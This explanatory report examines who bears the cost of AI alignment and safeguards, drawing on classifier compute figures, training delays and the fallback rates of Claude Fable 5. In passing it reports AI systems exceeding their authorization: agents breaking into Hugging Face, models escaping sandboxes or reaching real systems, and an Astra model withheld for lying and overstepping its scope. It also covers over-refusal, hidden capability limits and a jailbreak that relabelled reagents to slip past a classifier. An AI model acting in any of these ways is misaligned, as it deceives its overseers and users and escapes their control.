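# Who bears the alignment tax and who can avoid paying it

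## What is the alignment tax, and what does it mean to bear it?

The alignment tax is the extra burden of building and running an AI system that is aligned and safe, compared with an otherwise similar system built without that work. An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what the people in charge of it want. The burden can be money, researchers' time, computing power, a later release date or a product that does less. The entry on the term at LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, warns that the word "tax" can mislead readers into thinking only of money.

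The same entry describes two extreme cases. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no useful system. According to the entry, the truth probably lies somewhere between. The no-tax case counts only performance, though, and a developer in a hurry might still skip alignment work that takes three months, even if it leaves performance intact.

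### Where the term comes from

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry gives as the first recorded use a talk by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, at the EA Global conference in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. (A dictionary's first attestation is only the earliest its editors found, so the phrase may be somewhat older.)

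Yudkowsky (2017) described the tax as extra development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, he argued that aligning an AGI, a system with general intelligence rather than one narrow skill, takes extra code and testing and rules out some of the quickest methods. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other cuts every corner. He thought the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He based this estimate on analogies with rockets, spacecraft software and hospital equipment, so the 50% is a judgement about engineering in general, not a measurement of any AI project.

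In a talk, Christiano distinguished two things a person might want from an AI: that it robustly tries to do what they want, and that it is competent. The tax, in his words, is "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". A reader's summary under *AI alignment landscape*, his 2019 post about the talk, points out that his diagram applies the tax only to alignment, not competence. That makes sense commercially, since customers pay for competence anyway.

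He saw two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to be willing to pay it, which means companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, includes here both persuading individual actors to pay and helping groups coordinate to pay together. The other way is to reduce the tax, either by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or by making other algorithms easier to align, until the aligned version costs so little extra that developers choose it. The two approaches work together because developers need less willingness to pay a smaller tax.

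### Three taxes, and a way to measure one of them

Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, divided the tax further in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His undated post was online by 6 January 2023, when Orpheus16 (2023) shared it on LessWrong. Development taxes are the effort and money that go into alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate a model's answers. Performance taxes are the abilities a model loses compared with an unaligned baseline. Time-to-deployment taxes, which this report calls delay taxes, are the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model (one trained only on a very large body of text) into one aligned enough to release.

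Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already drawn nearly the same distinction for rival projects, which can compete on performance, cost or date. He kept the three separate because their importance depends on the kind of contest. Suppose the first system to cross some threshold improves so fast that its owner wins everything. Then a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it needs another 100 days. In a slow economic competition between many systems, the 100 days hardly matter, and price and quality decide the outcome. Combining the three taxes into a single total would hide which one matters in a given contest.

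Researchers have mostly studied the performance tax, and they usually read it off benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes it as a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre stands for the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) before safety training, and θ_safe for the parameters afterwards. A model that falls from 80 points to 77 has a tax of three points. If the score rises, the tax is negative. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early use of the term in machine learning, Amanda Askell and colleagues gave models programming tests with and without a prompt meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Small models did worse with the prompt, while models of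 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests calling such a gain an "alignment subsidy". *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) leaves no room for a subsidy, because it defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance and counts no tax where there is no drop.

Researchers have not settled whether some loss is inevitable. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training made reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, worse at reasoning, and concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable. But its experiments only trained models for reasoning first and safety second, and the paper limits its claim to that order. The safer reading seems to be that of the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which finds that studies measure different aspects of the trade-off and together do not justify assuming an unavoidable loss.

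It is hard to put a price on a three-point drop in a benchmark score, so Leike proposed measuring the performance tax in inference compute, the computing power a model uses each time it answers. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to match the unaligned model's performance on a task, the tax is T%.

One simple way to spend the extra compute is to have the model answer several times and keep the best answer. If the aligned model always needs two answers where the unaligned model needed one, it uses twice the compute, which is 100% more, so the tax is 100%. Leike's other example has the model sample four answers on 10% of tasks, and his post works this out as 4 × 10% = 40%. That is a slip, as a reader commented under the linkpost. Take 100 tasks of equal size:

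- The unaligned model answers each task once, which makes 100 answers.
- The aligned model gives four answers on 10 tasks and one answer on the other 90, which makes 40 + 90 = 130.

By Leike's own definition, the tax is 30%. The 40% figure comes from counting all four answers on the hard tasks as extra, but the unaligned model would have produced one of them too. Counting that way would make the tax 200% in the two-answer case, where Leike gives 100%. In general, if a share p of tasks needs n answers, the tax is p × (n − 1), ignoring the overhead of picking the best answer.

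The measure works only where more compute can restore what the model lost. When a safeguard blocks a request outright, no amount of sampling recovers the answer, so T is undefined. The measure also excludes development and delay taxes.

### Alignment is not the same as preventing misuse

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with its operator, H, when it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition is about motives and leaves out knowledge and skill. An assistant who buys apples because they sincerely believe H likes them is aligned, even if H would have preferred oranges.

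A system can therefore be aligned in this sense and still help its operator do something terrible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that misuse can occur even when a system does exactly what its user intends, because the instruction itself may be harmful. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), addresses both misuse, in which a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment, in which the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Against misuse, it proposes training models to refuse, monitoring users, and giving dangerous capabilities only to vetted people. Against misalignment, it proposes better oversight of the model during training and, in case that fails, security measures, including monitoring, that treat the model as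 an untrusted insider.

The boundary depends on who counts as the operator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A model that refuses to help a customer build a weapon is doing what its operator wants if the operator is the company that runs it, and one could call the refusal training alignment. If the operator is the customer, the same training is a safeguard against the operator. In practice people use the term for both. Leike's own example of a performance tax is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose cautious restrictions at launch made some legitimate uses harder. Those restrictions mostly concerned what users might do with it.

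Most of the costs that anyone has measured come from safeguards against misuse. Exceptions include the "monitorability tax" in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the extra inference compute for running a smaller model that thinks for longer and is easier to oversee. But figures for blocked requests or screening costs mostly measure the cost of stopping people from doing harm with present models. They are weak evidence on Christiano's question of how much it would cost to make a very capable system try to do what its operator wants. That cost could be much larger, or close to nothing.

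It is also unsafe to treat either cost as a substitute for the other, because spending on one may increase the need for the other. For example, a system that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to a malicious user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think other approaches could in principle avoid this.

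### The safeguards, and what happens when the model leaves the building

A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful output or action. Many safeguards come from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model at a small fraction of the original training cost. Fine-tuning on examples of declined requests teaches a model to refuse. Other safeguards are separate from the model. A classifier is an automated check that screens the model's inputs, outputs, or internal states, and it can stop an exchange that looks dangerous. When it stops a legitimate request, the result is called a false refusal. Some developers use a fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model so that the user gets a weaker answer instead of none.

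All of this assumes that the developer controls the machine the model runs on. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters, or weights. The download includes the refusal training, which is part of the weights, but not a classifier that runs on the developer's servers. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusal training, and a downstream modifier (someone who changes a model that others built) who does this pays only for the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may also weaken it unintentionally. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues from a mathematical analysis of training that ordinary fine-tuning can erode alignment without any attack or bad data.

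### Who pays first, and who ends up poorer

Economists distinguish who hands over a tax from who ends up poorer because of it, and call the latter the tax's incidence. A shop sends sales tax to the government, but if it raises its prices to cover the tax, its customers bear it. With the alignment tax, the developer is usually the first to pay for researchers and classifiers. How much of that money it recovers through higher prices, called the pass-through, depends on the market.

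Developers, and through them their investors and staff, bear the costs of alignment that developers cannot recover, including revenue lost while a finished product waits for safety work.

Users bear price rises, and they also bear losses that don't appear on any bill. A chemist whose legitimate question is refused goes without an answer, and a firm whose AI agent must stop and ask permission loses some of the time the agent was supposed to save. These losses fall on the user first, but they can also affect the developer, who loses a customer if the chemist moves to a rival's model.

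When nobody pays the alignment tax, third parties may be harmed. If a firm leaves out a safeguard and a criminal uses its model to defraud someone, the victim had no dealings with the firm. This is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. The victim bears the harm that paying the tax might have prevented, not the tax itself. That harm could be much larger than the tax or, where a safeguard does little good, smaller.

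### Reducing, shifting and avoiding

A developer that starts spending less on alignment may have done any of three things, with very different consequences for everyone else. It may have reduced the tax, which means getting the same protection with fewer resources. Leike reports that the alignment training for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, took about nine months, and that his colleagues could later do a comparable job within three by reusing the data and code. This saved about six months without shifting the burden to anyone else.

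A company that spends less on alignment may instead have shifted the tax to others. For example, it might replace its human reviewers with a cruder and stricter classifier, keeping harmful output as rare as before while saving on wages. Its users would then get more false refusals, so they would bear part of the tax.

Avoiding the tax means going without the safeguard, which relieves the avoider of the burden but shifts risk to the people the safeguard would have protected. From outside, this can look like a reduction in the tax. Suppose a developer's new model refuses far fewer requests. This could be because its classifier has become better at distinguishing chemists from poisoners, which reduces the tax, or because the company has only loosened the classifier's threshold for blocking requests, which avoids some of the tax. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how many harmful requests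 now get through, as well as the refusal rate.

How much of the tax someone avoids depends on when they act. A competitor that never builds safeguards avoids the development, performance and delay taxes. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals avoids only the performance tax, because the original developer has already spent the time and money on safeguards.

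## What does the tax cost developers?

Alignment and safeguards require computing power, staff, data and time, and they also lose developers some sales. Some of these costs grow with each customer request, while others stay the same however many customers there are. Almost all the published figures come from the developers themselves, and outsiders can rarely check them.

### Computing power

The most detailed figures concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models for help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of rules about what Claude may help with, generates example conversations from those rules, and trains the classifiers on the examples.

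The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check Claude's answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The extra compute grows with use because the classifiers run on every conversation.

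Checking the prompt and the answer separately let some attacks through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who got Claude to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. To address this, Anthropic used an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the prompt while Claude is still writing. The red-teamers Anthropic recruited to attack the system then found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt. But a larger model now had to read the answers, which raised compute by 50%.

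That 50% is relative to the compute the older classifiers use, not the compute Claude uses. If the older pair added 23.7% to Claude's compute, the exchange classifier would add about 36%.

To bring the cost down, Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front. The cheap one reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, so it can afford to be wrong fairly often: a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the first such system, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. For 100 conversations, if the expensive classifier costs one unit per conversation:

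- Checking everything with the expensive classifier costs 100 units.
- Checking everything with the cheap classifier costs about 33 units, and checking 10 conversations again with the expensive one costs 10 more, which makes 43.

Newer underlying models and better engineering saved more, and the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier.

The final version replaces the low-compute classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while it writes. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

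| System | Classifier compute (older type = 100) | Share of real queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

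Taking 3.5% of the original 23.7% gives about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic gives for running the final system on Claude Opus 4 traffic. This is only a rough check, because the system in the first row is a later rebuild of the one the 23.7% figure describes.

The refusal figure comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. At 0.05%, the system would refuse 500 queries in a million, compared with 3,800 at the original 0.38%. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, but the new design looks less important in the table. The rebuilt older system refused only 0.073% of queries, so most of the drop came before the probe. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

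The fall in compute looks like a reduction in the tax rather than an avoidance of it. The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the newer systems against one another, but they show no sign that Anthropic saved money by letting more attacks through. The evidence has limits, though. Cunningham and colleagues all work at Anthropic, although their paper passed review at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Experts working outside the bounty programme, in which Anthropic pays people for successful attacks, also found universal jailbreaks (single methods that work on most harmful questions) against the third system in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

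Anthropic published the 1% figure in January 2026. That same month, its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that classifiers against biological weapons account for "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some models and cut into the company's margins. He fears this cost will tempt other firms to drop such classifiers.

Both figures could be right, and the most likely explanation for the gap is that they describe different models. A classifier costs about the same to run whichever model it guards, so it adds proportionally more to the cost of a cheaper model. If screening a conversation costs one unit, it adds 1% to a model that costs 100 units to run and 5% to one that costs 20. The 1% figure is based on Opus 4, a large and expensive model. Amodei may also have been counting older classifiers still in service, since the final system had only just finished its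 trial. By the same rough arithmetic as above, the third system in the table would add between 6% and 7%. Amodei gave a share of the total while Anthropic gave an addition to the model's compute, but that difference is too small to explain the gap, since a cost that makes up 5% of the total is an addition of about 5.3%.

Even a small percentage of Anthropic's computing bill is a large sum. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue. If all of that had gone toward answering customers, classifiers would have cost about $90 million at 1% and $450 million at 5%. The actual cost at either rate would be lower, because the $8.95 billion also paid for training new models.

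### Staff and data

The best-known estimate of the cost of developing an aligned model is several years old. It is for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained, with the help of paid human raters, to follow instructions. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike, who worked at OpenAI, guessed that developing InstructGPT cost about 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He called the estimate "pretty rough" and gave no breakdown.

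Leike thought most of this cost was fixed, and that the same work on a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar effort. The cost also doesn't grow with the number of users. He added that in practice companies spend more on aligning larger models, because a more expensive model justifies a larger team.

Not all of the 5–20% was a burden, however. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Most of OpenAI's customers also preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without the training. OpenAI would therefore have had good commercial reasons to do much of this work even if it had not cared about safety. Training that makes a model safer often also makes it easier to sell, so it is hard to say how much of any figure for "safety spending" went to each purpose.

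Leike said the time needed for the work fell from nine months to three, but he warned against extrapolating from that. Once models do work that people struggle to judge, raters will need help from AI systems, and developers were still building the tools for that when he wrote. A developer can therefore reduce the time one method takes, then have to spend time on a new one when its next model is too capable for the old method.

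Developers may eventually hand much of this research to AI systems, which would turn part of the staff cost into a compute cost. In Leike's example, automated alignment research takes computing power worth 1% of a new model's development cost. If the AI systems doing the research have a 1,000% performance tax, they need eleven times the compute, and the total rises to 11%. He thought developers could tolerate such a tax in research, where the AI system is not competing for customers, though the same tax on a commercial product would be ruinous.

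Anthropic's classifiers also needed a lot of work before they saved any compute. The 2026 paper lists 29 authors, and red-teamers made about 1.7 million attempts against the four systems in the table. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system. This work recurs with each new version, but not with each new customer.

Some of the burden on staff does not appear in a company's financial accounts. After a series of security failures at OpenAI in 2026, an employee who works on the safety of its agents wrote that the previous months had been "hell" for the safety teams and that he had missed his sister's wedding, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. This is one person's account, although OpenAI confirmed that he works there.

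### Delay

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026 for safety or security reasons. OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release for two weeks. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

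In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause also covered internal inference, so staff could not use the company's frontier models as usual. Training and internal inference resumed on 1 October.

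The new arrangements also create ongoing work and constraints. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes "high-compute red-teaming", in which its strongest models searched for ways out of the restricted environments. They found several, which OpenAI then had to close. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

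Anthropic delayed the pre-training of a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company postponed the start of the run, which is cheaper than abandoning one halfway, although some headlines called this a halt. Only part of the delay counts as alignment tax. Stolen weights could let criminals run a model without safeguards, but any company would also pay to prevent the theft of such an expensive product.

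Anthropic also scaled back some work after four of its models reached real computer systems during security tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic put the pause at several weeks in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

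OpenAI also gave up a planned October release, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help. OpenAI held it back in late September, saying it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Customers therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra, depending on when in October the cancelled model would have appeared.

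OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to Christiano's idea of the tax than the classifiers are, because OpenAI delayed the model over how it behaved when given ordinary work, not over the risk that a criminal might misuse it. But business customers also don't want an agent that exceeds its authority. OpenAI might have lost more if the model had damaged customers' systems than it lost by waiting, so part of the delay was ordinary quality control.

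A developer that delays a new model by a week must still pay salaries and many of its bills for computing power. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) puts Anthropic's agreements for computing capacity at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it cannot cancel. But a company that is short of computing power can use the idle chips to serve customers or train something else. The larger cost is probably the revenue that the new model would have brought in. That cost depends on the length of the delay and on how much business is waiting for the model, unlike staff costs, which are mostly fixed, or costs that build up with each request.

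Bloomberg's analysts, cited in etnet's *【ＡＩ】彭博經濟研究：OpenAI推遲模型發布，凸顯人工智能安全競爭成本* (2026), argued that competition makes delays and repeated retraining more costly for OpenAI because customers can already buy models of similar quality elsewhere. The cost of a delay therefore also depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

### Sales forgone

Companies say little about the sales they lose in this way. Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release but does not appear to have published any estimate of the lost revenue. The closest first-hand statement is Anthropic's general warning, in its October 2026 filing for an initial public offering (IPO), that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, as NDTV reports.

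Such a warning is weak evidence of the size of the loss. Companies list many possible misfortunes in these filings, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. Anthropic also had reasons to make the cost of safety sound small, since it was trying to sell shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. Amodei has an incentive to make the cost sound large when he writes for the public about margins that Anthropic sacrifices.

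Investors have had some notice that they may bear part of the cost. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. It must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the amounts. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. Suppose a new model would have raised that revenue by some percentage, and the company releases it 30 days late:

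- If the model would have added 1%, the company forgoes about $55 million.
- If it would have added 10%, the company forgoes about $550 million.

Both percentages are invented, and both results overstate the lost profit, because the company avoids the cost of serving those extra customers and some of them will buy the model when it arrives. But a customer who moves to a rival during those 30 days may stay there for years.

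There is some evidence that being behind reduces sales, though the effect is hard to separate from other causes. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% over those three months, which he considers slow for the company. He attributes this largely to models that customers liked less than OpenAI's, but also mentions claims of a seasonal dip. Leike gives the older case of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two image generators that had looser limits than DALL·E 2 and became more widely used. He warned that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. Still, he thought being even 10% more expensive could lose a developer many customers over time, because a firm that uses a model through a programming interface can switch to another very cheaply.

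Developers can still lose sales after releasing a model. In a filing quoted by The New Republic, Anthropic says it may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" if dangerous abilities come to light after release. Caution before launch reduces sales, but it also makes this later expense less likely.

### Why fixed costs weigh more on small firms

A fixed cost takes a larger share of revenue from a small company than from a large one. In a hypothetical example, two companies each spend $100 million a year on a safety programme. That is 1% of revenue for the company with $10 billion in revenue and 20% for the one with $500 million.

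Costs that grow with use don't have this effect. Suppose both companies spend 40% of their revenue on running their models, and classifiers raise that cost by 5%, or 2% of revenue. This brings the total alignment tax to 3% of revenue for the large company and 22% for the small one, and the fixed programme accounts for the whole difference.

The large company can also afford to spend more on research to reduce its computing bill. Anthropic's engineers put time and money into cutting the extra compute its classifiers needed from 23.7% to about 1%. For a company whose models cost $1 billion a year to run before screening, the same improvement would save about $227 million a year. For one whose models cost $10 million, it would save about $2.3 million, which might not pay for the research.

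Real small firms are often better off than this suggests. They can copy published methods, including this one from Anthropic, although using a probe requires access to a model's internal numbers. They may also need less protection if their models are less capable. Anthropic added its classifiers against biological weapons only in mid-2025, when its tests showed that its models were nearing the point where they might pose a risk. A firm is in real difficulty when it has a highly capable model and little revenue, because it needs much the same protection as its largest competitors but has far fewer sales to pay for it.

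## What does the tax cost users?

Part of the alignment tax falls on users, who don't get some of the answers they ask for and spend time supervising. Refusals and fallbacks mostly affect people in a few professions, such as virology and computer security, whose ordinary work resembles an attack. Restricted autonomy, where an AI agent must stop and ask before it acts, affects nearly everyone who uses a coding agent, but most of them can switch the restriction off.

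### Claude Fable 5's fallbacks

The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 as its most capable generally available model. Anthropic warned in its launch announcement that without safeguards people could use the model to cause serious damage, especially in cybersecurity, so classifiers screened every request. If a request was flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

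On the same day, Anthropic gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. Comparing the two models is close to the comparison that defines the tax. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions with no fallback, so nearly all of the performance tax falls on sessions in which a classifier fires.

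Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, while Fable 5's covered most requests in biology and chemistry. The company had tested the model on one step in designing adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies, and it did better than AI systems built specifically for work on proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

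Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had expected the launch version to frustrate biologists. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. Anthropic spared itself and all its customers that delay, and biologists bore a performance tax instead.

### Why the published rates differ so much

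Anthropic estimated at launch that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Some secondary reports give 0.05% of queries instead. That figure is not in the launch announcement, and it matches the refusal rate from the earlier classifier trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so reporters probably confused the two systems.

Outside testers found higher rates, which DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch collected in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity.

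All of these figures can be true because they are averages over different mixtures of requests. Suppose that the classifiers flag 95% of requests about biology or cybersecurity and 0.5% of everything else. (Both numbers are invented.) The overall rate then depends almost entirely on how many requests concern those two fields:

| Mixture of requests | Share about biology or cybersecurity | Overall fallback rate |
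|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 4% | 4.3% |
| A general benchmark with more science | 8% | 8.1% |
| Only biology and cybersecurity questions | 100% | 95% |

The units also differ, because Anthropic counts a session once, however many requests it contains. If an average session had 20 requests and each affected session had a single fallback, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would affect only 0.25% of requests.

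An average can also improve because the users who lose the most stop using the model. A virologist who has learned that Fable 5 won't answer her questions will use another model, and the average will no longer include her blocked requests.

A large loss in one field can barely change a model's average score. Vals AI tested Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, then rescored the results with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

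When Opus 4.8 answered the flagged GPQA questions as a fallback, the combined score was among the best of any model, so a scientist with questions of that kind lost very little. Anthropic's own apps switch to the fallback automatically. Through the API, which other companies' software uses, a flagged request returns no answer unless the customer has set up a fallback.

The switch seems to hurt performance more on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on those where the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8. The science tasks that triggered the classifiers may also be harder, which could explain part of the gap.

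Anthropic at first hid one of the restrictions. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. The estimate does not cover fallbacks in general.

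A hidden restriction probably harms the affected user more than a refusal would, because someone who doesn't know an answer is weak won't look for a better one. It also gives other users a reason to doubt the answers they get. Researchers protested within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the restriction visible. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

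### What the August retuning changed

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a more precise biology classifier. Staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to specify which harmless uses are exempt, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, lab results or biology coursework now see far fewer fallbacks, and clinicians get more help.

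How much a user gained depended on where they used the model. Fallbacks across all subjects reportedly fell 67% on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, but only 7% on the API. If biology fallbacks fell 85% in both places and the other kinds stayed the same, biology had made up about 79% of all fallbacks on Claude.ai (67 ÷ 85) and about 8% on the API (7 ÷ 85). That would make sense if consumers often ask about their health while API customers mostly build software and run into the cybersecurity classifier.

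Professional biologists gained little. Anthropic still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, now Opus 5, and it conceded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Research on a treatment can look just like research on a weapon. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request about the toxin gives a classifier little evidence of the user's purpose.

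For everyday health questions, the retuning seems to reduce the tax rather than avoid it. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. But the announcement doesn't give figures for how many harmful requests got through before and after the change, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim.

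More capable models bring the same problem back. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 does not fall back to another model on biology requests, because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. The stronger Opus 5.5 does fall back on dual-use biology requests. So virologists may be the last to benefit when a new model gets better at virology. People who work in cybersecurity have a similar choice between a stronger model and fewer fallbacks. Opus 5 falls back less often than Fable 5 on their requests, as The Batch reported in *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, but it is a weaker model.

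### The bill for a blocked request

A user may also have to pay for a request that Fable 5 never answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* sets out the rules as of September 2026:

- If a classifier for biology, distillation or AI development blocks a request before any output, Anthropic charges for the request.
- If a cybersecurity classifier does the same, Anthropic doesn't charge.
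- If the block comes partway through an answer, Anthropic charges for the input and for whatever the model had already written.
- If Opus then answers, Anthropic charges for that answer separately at Opus's rates, with a credit for the extra cost of loading the conversation into a second model.

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It says that false positives are rarest in the categories it charges for. The charges are small. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request with 100,000 tokens of attached documents would cost $1. If the block was a mistake and the customer had no fallback, they would get nothing for that $1.

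One flag can affect a whole conversation, which may be the greater nuisance. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. Even then, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again, although editing it often helps.

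Users can turn off automatic switching, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

### When defenders sound like attackers

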